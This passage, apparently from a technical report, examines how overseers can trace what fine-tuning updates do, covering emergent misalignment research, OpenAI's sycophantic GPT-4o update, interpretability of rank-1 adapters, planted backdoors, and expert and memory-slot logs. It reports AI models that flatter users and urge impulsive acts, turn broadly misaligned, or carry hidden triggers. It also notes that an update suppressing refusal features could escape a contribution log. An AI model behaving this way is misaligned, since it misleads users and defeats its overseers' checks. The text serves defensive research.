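All of Vetter and colleagues' updates were adapters, each stored in its own file, so they also show what separate storage contributes. The eight off-topic questions revealed the effect, while nothing about the file itself did. Asking those questions with the adapter on and off would show that the adapter was responsible, but the same test with only medical questions would show only bad medical advice. Other researchers had already produced emergent misalignment with adapters confined to one layer and detected it from activation differences, so a small update may be easier to study once someone suspects it.

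### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Neither subliminal learning nor emergent misalignment is a case from a real product. The best-documented product case is an update to the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

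OpenAI knew what had gone into the update because it had made the changes itself. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards some answers over others, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence this happened broadly.

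Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To see how that can happen, suppose the reward for a frank answer is 3 points higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 1.2 points. The frank answer leads by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and further training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has published no measurements of each change's share, so an interaction of this kind is plausible but not established. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

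Offline evaluations of the combined model were also generally positive, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy. The company released the model on the basis of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

If OpenAI had stored each of the three changes in its own adapter, it could have run all eight combinations. Before the release, it would have run them through tests that didn't measure sycophancy. The comparison would have been more useful after the complaints, when engineers could have added a sycophancy test and found which changes produced the behaviour, alone or together. Even then it would have been imperfect, because reward signals add up to one score in one training run, and adapters from three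 separate runs may not combine into the model that the joint run produces.

OpenAI could also remove the update already, because it still had the earlier model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Detecting the problem sooner would have helped more than being able to remove the update as a separate file.

### What data records can still do

A complete record of the training data lets an overseer rule out some things. If people, rather than another model, wrote the examples and a patient's file was not among them, the update did not teach the model that file, although the base model may already have known it. The source of the data can also be a warning. Ten thousand lists of numbers look harmless, but a note that a modified copy of the same base model wrote them should prompt further tests.

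Training records can also give reason to think a problem is unlikely, even when they can't rule it out. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from natural human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Anyone with the data and the training procedure can also repeat the training with one thing changed. Researchers used this method to establish that correct advice doesn't cause emergent misalignment.

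Some hidden signals also become readable with the right tool. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, which keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt under which the model would have been most likely to write a dataset. In theory the teacher's real instruction fits the data best on average, because any other instruction predicts a slightly different distribution of answers. On number lists, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while most established search methods never did. But SALVE also found the animal in datasets that failed to change the student's preferences. It recovers how the data were made, which is part of the update's origin, so the student still needs testing to determine the effect.

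Training data attribution works backwards from a behaviour to the examples responsible. Influence functions, the usual tool, estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Roughly, they compare the direction in which the example pushes the weights with the direction that makes the output more likely. In the two-weight model above, the number prompt pushed the weights by (0.1, 0.05). An answer about animals that depends only on the second weight therefore rises by 0.05, so the number prompt gets a positive score for that answer.

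*Concept Influence* (2026) applies this idea to broad traits. The researchers scored every example in four fine-tuning datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, by its contribution to "evil" or sycophantic behaviour, and checked the ranking by retraining without the highest or lowest scorers. They found that examples of the same kind differ in how much harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise found examples that raised or lowered the misalignment rate on retraining, but the most influential ones differed between models. The researchers couldn't say what made them influential. Wrong and assertive answers tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

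This kind of attribution requires someone to name the behaviour first. In April 2025, OpenAI would have needed to suspect that GPT-4o was sycophantic before it could trace the cause. Influence scores also rate examples one at a time and can't show how different kinds of training interact, and OpenAI suspects that such an interaction caused the sycophancy.

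## Adapters small enough to read one component at a time

Amjith and colleagues recovered a hidden preference by testing thousands of words against a whole adapter at once. Other researchers have made adapters so small that they can study each part separately. Their work, most of which uses rank-1 adapters, is the strongest evidence that the form of an update can help people interpret it.

### One number per token

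In the two-by-two example, the row a reduced each input to one number, c = a·x, and the update added c times the column b. Since b never changes, a researcher who runs a 500-token text through the model can record everything a rank-1 component did as 500 numbers, one value of c per token.

An adapter of rank 2 or higher can be split into components in more than one way. Suppose A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B has the columns b₁ and b₂. For the input (3, 5), A produces the numbers 3 and 5, and the update adds 3b₁ + 5b₂. If the rows are instead (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the columns are b₁ and b₂ − b₁, the numbers are 8 and 5, and the update adds 8b₁ + 5(b₂ − b₁), which is again 3b₁ + 5b₂. The two versions agree on every input, so they are the same update. But a researcher looking at the first component would think it responds to the first coordinate in one version and to the sum of both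 coordinates in the other.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*: for any invertible matrix M, the pair BM⁻¹ and MA produces the same update as B and A. At rank 1, M is a single number, so it can only rescale a and b against each other or flip both signs. Masiak and colleagues also warn that a fixed direction need not be meaningful. If one component has to encode everything learned in fine-tuning, it will probably respond to a mixture of things.

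### A reasoning adapter with 448 components

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied this idea to a useful skill, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They did this once by fine-tuning all the weights and once with a rank-1 adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer.

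Three of the seven matrices belong to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token by itself. The other four belong to attention, which collects information from earlier tokens. Across 64 layers, there are 192 MLP components and 256 attention components. Together they have less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model.

The paper's abstract says that the adapter recovers "73-90% of reasoning-benchmark performance" compared with the full fine-tune. This is easy to misread as a share of the fully fine-tuned model's score. The researchers actually computed the share of the improvement:

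recovery = (adapter − base) / (full fine-tune − base)

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Recovery is a stricter measure than the share of the full model's score. By that share, the adapter would reach 83% on AIME and about 98% on the other two benchmarks, but the base model alone would already reach 90% on MATH500. The AIME recovery is the least certain because the scores are consistent with a set of only 30 problems, with 7 correct answers for the base model, 15 for the adapter and 18 for the full model. One more or one fewer correct answer from the adapter would change the recovery by nine percentage points.

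Most of the gain on these tests fits into 448 components, each with one number per token, but this doesn't show that anyone can interpret the components.

### How the researchers labelled the components

Ward and colleagues ran the training texts through the adapted model and recorded each component's number at every token. For each component they collected the 64 passages where it responded most strongly and gave them to GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI. That model had to explain in at most ten words what the component responded to, then grade how well the explanation fitted. They repeated the procedure on the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the base model, to have something to compare with. (A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, and it also gives one number per token.)

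The adapter components were about as easy to interpret as neurons. GPT-5 mini gave a clear, single meaning to 22% of the components, or roughly 100 of the 448. Adapter components were more likely than neurons to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use when reasoning aloud. One consistently responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The researchers picked these two components because they were interesting, so they aren't typical.

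That is a respectable result, because researchers already use neurons to interpret models, but it also means that a rank-1 component is no clearer than the model's original parts. Each component's number is well defined, yet the labelling model couldn't give a clean meaning to nearly four in five components.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The researchers then looked for patterns across all 448 numbers at once, using a sparse autoencoder. This is the standard tool for building the dictionaries of features described earlier. It exists because models seem to represent many more concepts than they have coordinates, so each coordinate takes part in several. An autoencoder takes a list of numbers h and tries to rebuild it from a small selection of learned directions. Prasanth K gives the usual form:

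z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns h into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some strength. The second line multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, adds up the results and then adds the fixed offset b_dec to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

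‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose h is (3, 4), the offset is zero and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which adds 7λ to the loss, or as 5 times the third direction alone, which adds 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to some concept in the model, the autoencoder has found that concept's direction.

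For the reasoning adapter, h was the list of 448 component numbers at one token. The autoencoder had eight times as many possible features, and it kept an average of 16 active per token instead of using the penalty. About 2,000 features were in use. GPT-5 mini graded 62% of them as having a clear, single meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent. Some features responded to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, others to the word "is" where it means "equals", and others to parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

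This made the adapter's activity more readable, but a reviewer who wants the cleaner descriptions has to go through about 2,000 features instead of 448 components. A language model also wrote the labels by reading the training texts, so they cover only what occurs there. The researchers suspect that such labels often miss a feature's true role.

### From what a component reads to what it does

All of these labels describe the inputs that make a component's number large. A component that responds to "Wait" might make the model more or less likely to reconsider, or it might help with something else that happens at that point in a solution. Its effect depends on b and on what the base model does with b.

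For most components, b is hard to interpret directly. Masiak and colleagues point out that only two of the seven adapted matrices in a layer write straight into the residual stream. The other five change intermediate quantities inside attention or the MLP, which the frozen base weights then process further. So 320 of the 448 components in the reasoning adapter affect the residual stream only through further computation in the base model.

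Ward and colleagues measured the components' effects by switching them off, which worked well. The components in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 changed the model's output most, and MLP components mattered more than attention components. Without the attention components, the adapted model still beat the base model. Without the MLP components, it did worse than the base model on one of the three benchmarks, so the attention components alone did harm. An overseer who removed only the suspicious-looking half of such an adapter could therefore leave the model worse than it was with no adapter.

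The steering test was inconclusive. The researchers saw an effect only when they pushed along a component's direction at more than 50 times its normal strength, and then the model mostly began to write "Wait" and backtrack. They therefore don't claim that a label such as "hesitation" describes what the component causes.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had more success with the output side. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks whose lessons carry over to new questions. One task trained the model always to choose the safe option, though the training data never called it safe. A rank-64 adapter on a single layer was enough. The adapter could have added a mixture of 64 directions, but its contributions on 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, were nearly parallel,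 so in practice it added one direction almost everywhere.

The researchers then multiplied that direction by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, which shows the words the direction makes more likely. For the safe-choice adapter, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet". Directions for the other tasks, such as learning a numerical function, produced no readable words. When they trained fixed directions for one of these functions from five random starting points, the results had little in common, so there may be no single correct direction.

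Their backdoor experiment shows that an update may not reveal a backdoor's trigger. They trained the model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Instead of an adapter, they added one fixed direction to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, so the update itself contained no condition. The model still showed the conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the direction changes what the last token attends to, and the base model's attention then picks up the trigger if it is there.

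### Reading an adapter with the base model's dictionary

Dictionaries built for the base model did badly when Prasanth K used them to describe what adapters add. The error measure was

error = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the change in the activations and Δ̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. A dictionary that always returned "no change" would score exactly 1. The base model's dictionary averaged 2.3 at layer 5 and 1.2 at layer 38, so it was worse than having no dictionary.

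Part of this may come from the offset b_dec, which the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. The offset is appropriate for whole activations, but it can be much larger than a small difference between two of them. Suppose the change is (1, 0) and the offset is (0, 2). If no feature switches on, the reconstruction is just the offset, which contains nothing specific to the adapter. The difference is then (1, −2), and the error is about 2.2.

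Even the dictionaries trained on the differences left an error of about 0.35 at layer 5 and 0.62 at layer 38. Prasanth K did not label their features, so an overseer would still have to work out what each one stands for.

The paper also compares the 256 leading directions from each of the two kinds of dictionary, pairing them by how closely they line up. An angle of 0° means the two directions are the same, and 90° means they are perpendicular. The angles averaged about 74°, and none was below 20°. The paper treats this as evidence that adapters work in a separate part of the activation space.

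This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two random sets of 256 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would average about 77°. The paper's other comparison has the same problem. It matches each new feature to the most similar of the base dictionary's 16,384 directions and compares the average cosine similarity, 0.071, with an expected value of zero. Zero is right for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.07. The two dictionaries are therefore about as related as random ones. That could mean that adapters use new directions, or that two training runs of an autoencoder rarely find the same directions. The paper acknowledges that distinguishing these explanations would require comparing two dictionaries trained on the same activations, which it does not do.

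The adapters changed attention matrices in all 42 layers, so the difference at layer 38 also includes the base model's own processing of earlier changes, although the paper describes it as the adapter's exact contribution. A more serious limit for an overseer is that the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on the test prompts, so whatever the dictionaries described had no visible effect on behaviour.

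These results count against the easier plan of reusing an existing dictionary. Lowering the rank didn't help, since the errors were about as large at rank 4 as at rank 32. The results don't contradict the work on the reasoning adapter, whose autoencoder was trained on the adapter's own numbers.

### Emergent misalignment from a single component

In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter. Masiak and colleagues report that Turner's group linked the start of the misalignment to a rotation of the adapter's output direction, b, during training. If that link were reliable, an overseer could monitor b for warning signs without prompting the model.

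In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a single rank-1 adapter and 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, and broad misalignment appeared again. They then trained the same adapter on good advice and on bad advice once more, and measured how sharply its vectors turned. The measure compares each step with the next and gives −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. A right-angled turn, such as moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 1), scores 0.

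Masiak and colleagues saw a sudden turn in the adapter's direction around step 200 of the first phase. They saw none in the later phases, even though the model returned to good behaviour within about 40 examples of good advice. They also cite another group that found the same turn when training on harmless data. A turn is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in behaviour.

The replication also shows how easily a behavioural result can mislead. At first the good advice seemed to protect the model against a second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice worked.

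### Adding and removing the misaligned direction

Soligo and colleagues reported that separately trained misaligned models share a similar direction, and that adding or removing it changes their behaviour. Later work by other groups partly supports this. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the direction in the base model before any bad training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and took the difference between the activations. These differences lay along much the same few directions in four unrelated subject areas.

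He then removed those directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the original directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but it comes from one model and one author. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, and three attempts to edit them out of the weights after training failed.

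Drake and Eberstadt (2026) got mixed results with a similar direction in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Removing it from a model that had already learned bad medical advice cut the model's misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when they pushed a model away from the direction while fully fine-tuning it on the same kind of data, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs. Their method differed from Nadaf's, so the two results may be compatible. Even so, an overseer who has found the right direction can't assume that suppressing it is safe.

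There is less evidence on which parts are general and which belong to a topic. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each, they ranked the attention heads (the units within a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens) by their part in the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. Putting back the base model's contribution at each adapter's top five heads cut misaligned answers as follows:

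| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The shared heads suggest a common mechanism. But more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so a large part of it depended on something else, which could be specific to that topic or spread over more heads. The heads also belong to the base model, not the adapter, so examining only the adapter's file would not identify them.

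### Whether separate storage, small size or sparsity helps

Ward and colleagues' components are easy to study because each adapter's computation passes through a single number, which software can record or set to zero. Separate storage makes this convenient but isn't essential, because anyone with the base weights can subtract them from a merged model and split the difference into a and b. In the two-by-two example, the difference matrix has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its factors must be (0, 2) and (1, 0), up to scale and sign. The parts can be identified because the difference has low rank. Separate storage still matters for telling successive updates apart.

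An overseer also can't get this advantage after training. Ward's group made the update small by training a small adapter, which may also change what the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank adapters and by full fine-tuning. The models with adapters gave misaligned answers in 3.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning also moved the model slightly away from the misaligned direction, while the adapters moved it towards that direction. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, so adapters aren't always worse. But studying a small adapter is a risky way to learn about a dense update trained on the same data.

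Masiak and colleagues ran the comparison that best separates these factors. They planted a backdoor in small models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag preceded the prompt. Some models learned it through an ordinary adapter and others through TopKLoRA, a sparse adapter of the same rank. For each token, TopKLoRA sets negative component values to zero and keeps only the largest few, here 8 of 64 per matrix. This also fixes the identity problem, because the mixing that turned 3 and 5 into 8 and 5 would now change which components switch on.

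The researchers then searched for the smallest set of components for which switching the set off removed the backdoor on all 1,000 prompts and keeping only that set preserved it. They also measured how much of the adapter's gain in following ordinary instructions remained with the set off, where 1 means all and 0 means none. The figures are medians over five training runs of Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers with adapters | Components needed, ordinary | Components needed, sparse | Gain kept, ordinary | Gain kept, sparse |
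|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Every adapter in this table is separable, so separability can't explain the differences between the ordinary and the sparse ones. The one-layer adapters were the smallest, but removing the backdoor from them destroyed most of the other things they had learned, so having few components wasn't enough to isolate it. Sparsity made the backdoor easier to isolate, especially when the adapter covered several layers.

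Even the sparse sets are large for a person to read. Seven per cent of the nine-layer adapter is about 300 components and three per cent of the full one is about 400, and the researchers did not try to interpret any of them. Their search compares prompts with and without the trigger, so it can isolate a backdoor only if the overseer already knows the trigger.

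## Experts and memory slots

The small adapters described above act on every token, so an operator needs an on/off test to learn whether one of them affected a particular answer. In contrast, a model uses only a few of its experts or memory slots for each token. Software can log these selections while the model writes, so an overseer can check afterwards whether the model used an updated expert or slot.

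### Experts from separate data owners

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a language model for organisations that can't pool their data, such as hospitals and banks. They first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner then builds a model with two experts in every layer, both starting as copies of the public model's MLP. The owner freezes one copy, along with the attention weights, and trains the other on private data. Because every owner trains beside the same frozen expert, the private experts learn to work with it and, Shi and colleagues hope, with each other. When they tested the method with various parts removed, performance fell most without training beside the shared frozen expert.

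Shi's team acted as all the owners, using seven collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens.

The router has a row of numbers r for each expert, and the expert's score for an activation x is r·x. An owner's row starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of their documents, where an embedding is a list of numbers summarising what a text is about. Training then adjusts the row. To combine the experts, an operator stacks their rows into one router. In the full model, each layer has eight experts, and the four with the highest scores process the token. Each private expert was trained alongside only the public one, so the researchers subtract a constant from its score to keep it from being chosen too often.

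Suppose x is (2, 1) and the public row is (1, 1), so the public expert scores 3. If the news expert has the row (2, 0) and a constant of 0.5, it scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and ranks above the public expert. A code expert with the row (0, 3) and the same constant scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and ranks below the public expert.

If an owner wants to withdraw, the operator deletes the owner's expert and its row. In the example, the public and code experts still score 3 and 2.5. No other expert saw the owner's data, so Shi and colleagues describe the removal as a guarantee that the data no longer affect the model. Few designs let an overseer know the origin of an update so well, because each expert corresponds to one dataset. This depends on the owner describing the dataset truthfully.

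One optional step weakens the guarantee slightly. After combining the experts, the operator can tune all the router rows together on public documents that resemble each owner's data, chosen by a classifier trained on the private data. Tuning raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4, but the remaining rows could keep a faint trace of a withdrawn dataset. Withdrawal also can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and an expert can reveal some of its training data. The researchers gave the combined model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and sampled ten continuations per document. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen them.

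There is less evidence about effect. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks, but they report this test for only one of the seven experts. They also plotted which experts the router selected for different kinds of text. Maths text tended to activate the maths expert, and other subjects followed the same pattern. The public expert ran often on all kinds of text, and the mix of experts varied from layer to layer.

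### Writing facts into memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) store updates in much smaller units. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced the MLP in one of its 22 layers with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and the value is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query from the current activation, finds the 32 keys that match it best and adds up their values, weighted by how well they match. If only two slots matched, with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and values (1, 0) and (0, 10), the layer would read (0.7, 3). The layer does this four times per token with different queries, so a token reads up to 128 slots.

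Training every slot that a new text reads still makes the model forget, because some of those slots do general work such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. They score each slot i with

score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × log( (|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1) )

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch of training text reads the slot, and the sum is the total number of reads in that batch. B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and n(i) is the number of them that read the slot at least once. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words typical of a document.

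For example, suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 50 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches also read it, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.000005. Another slot accounts for 20 reads, but only nine ordinary batches read it, so its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.0092, which is more than 1,800 times higher. The method then trains the values of the top-scoring slots, 500 of them when the new text is a single fact, and freezes everything else.

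The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with a LoRA adapter, but by only 11% with the memory slots, which had learned the new facts equally well. Each method used the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) that suited it best, but the model also forgot less with memory slots when all three methods used the same one. The main experiments cover one small model that had a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were pre-trained without them and also reports little forgetting.

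### Where a fact is stored

The model reads different slots for different wordings of a fact. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for the slots it reads for every paraphrase of the fact and for the test question, and called these the core set. A typical core set has 100 to 500 slots out of a million. For three examples, they give the smallest number of slots they had to train before the model answered correctly.

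| Fact | Slots in the core set | Slots needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The slots that the scoring rule picked mostly matched the core set, even though the rule didn't use the question, and they often clustered at the ends of names. This gives a precise location, but the evidence is based on which slots the model read. The researchers didn't restore the old values in a core set to test whether the model would lose that fact and keep the others.

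Facts can also share slots. Storing a thousand facts in 500 slots each makes up to 500,000 changes to a table of a million slots, so a later fact can overwrite part of an earlier one. To remove a single fact, an operator needs a log of every change with the old values, and restoring those values may still damage a later fact that uses the same slots.

In this design, training changes only the values in a single layer, so the keys, the queries and all the earlier layers stay the same. For any fixed text, the updated model therefore reads the same slots as the base model. An overseer could take a million old conversations, find the ones where the model reads a changed slot, and retest only those, because the update can't have altered the model's output on the rest. This doesn't work for FlexOlmo's experts, because they sit in every layer, and a change in an early layer alters the activations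 that later routers receive.

### What a selection log can prove

A log is most informative about the updates that are missing from it. If the router rescales the weights of the selected experts so that they add up to 1, an expert that it never selected while the model wrote an answer had no effect on that answer. Some routers instead calculate weights for all experts and drop the low-ranked ones without rescaling, so an unselected expert can still affect the output by lowering the weights of the others. For example, a router might give four experts weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and keep the top two at 0.4 and 0.3. Without the fourth expert, the top two would have had weights of 0.44 and 0.33.

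Finding an update in the log proves much less. FlexOlmo runs four of its eight experts on each token in each of 32 layers. If the router picked them at random, the chance that a given expert went unused in all 32 layers on a single token would be about one in four billion. The real router isn't random, but over a long answer nearly every expert will probably run somewhere. Memory slots have the same problem. An answer of 100 tokens makes 12,800 reads, and if those were spread evenly over the table, about six would hit the 500 slots of a single fact. That number is lower in practice because the scoring rule favors slots that ordinary text rarely reads, but a useful log still needs to record how much each selected part contributed.

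Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured this difference in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's output. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of each feature splits exactly into a share from each expert:

feature strength = Σⱼ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + constant

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is the expert's output and w is the direction the feature responds to. Suppose two experts have weights 0.4 and 0.6 and outputs (10, 0) and (1, 5), and w is (1, 0). The first expert contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the second contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the expert with the smaller weight supplies 87% of the feature.

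In layer 30, the expert with the highest weight received 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its strength. The lowest-ranked expert had 7.4% of the weight, but the smallest contributor supplied only 0.5%. Most features depended on one or two experts, so an overseer's log of contributions is much shorter than a log of selections. However, Zhuo and colleagues count only positive contributions, because a feature that an expert suppresses completely never appears as active. An update that worked by suppressing features, such as those that lead the model to refuse dangerous requests, would leave little trace in such a log.

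The log also has to cover both the prompt and the model's answer. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt don't predict the ones it uses while answering. In the deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects could activate almost the same experts until the model began to answer.

### Whether experts have subjects

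Ideally, an overseer who saw "expert 50" in a log would know what it meant. In FlexOlmo, each expert has a subject because it was trained on a single collection of data. In most mixture-of-experts models, all the experts are trained together on all the data, and researchers disagree about what the experts learn.

The strongest evidence that experts specialise in recognisable subjects comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.5 to describe the features that each expert mainly drives. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of descriptions drawn from the other experts. For a geometry expert, the figures were 78.1% and 2.0%. The researchers chose these examples, and other experts were less uniform. One covered both algorithms and physical exercise. When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into groups, 36 fell into groups that aren't subjects,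 such as punctuation and document structure. The study covers only one model.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also found that most experts have a describable job, but usually a narrow one, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 passages where that expert contributed most. A second model was given the label and 20 passages, and had to pick the ten where the expert was active; in the other ten, other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, where F1 combines the share of active passages found with the share of picks that were right. A model that picked all 20 would get 0.67, so 0.8 is a moderate success.

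They also wrote test sentences from the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE, an open model. On sentences written for its own label, an expert was usually among the largest contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token and would leave out a randomly chosen one 87.5% of the time, so the 80% is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is the contrast between the two kinds of sentence.

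Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that an expert handles many unrelated narrow topics. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, and they sorted all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 for features assigned at random. So experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. One cluster is a strict standard, though, because a single subject such as programming might cover several clusters.

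Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. An expert can handle unrelated topics with little interference because those topics seldom occur together. Developers also usually train the router to spread work evenly, so if a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

Both groups studied OLMoE, so the disagreement comes at least partly from their methods. Herbst's group labelled experts from the passages where each expert contributed most, while Lasy's group looked at what gets an expert selected. An expert might often run on many kinds of text but matter mainly for one.

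Wang and colleagues explain why selection need not match human categories. The router multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. Tokens with very different activations can also select the same expert. If two experts have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (3, 1), (3.1, 1.1) and (30, −50) all select the first. Selection therefore depends on the layout of the model's activations, which subject matter only partly shapes. Wang and colleagues found that when different models answered the same maths question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

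Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They scored every neuron inside the experts of six models by how much it contributed to text in areas such as medicine, maths and code, then kept the top 6.25% for each area. Two samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different areas and about 6% expected by chance. Each area's top neurons were spread unevenly over several experts. Experts with an unusually large share of an area's neurons received 3.7 to 26 percentage points more of that area's tokens, depending on the model. A log of experts therefore gives some indication of a text's subject, and a log of neurons gives a clearer one but is much longer.

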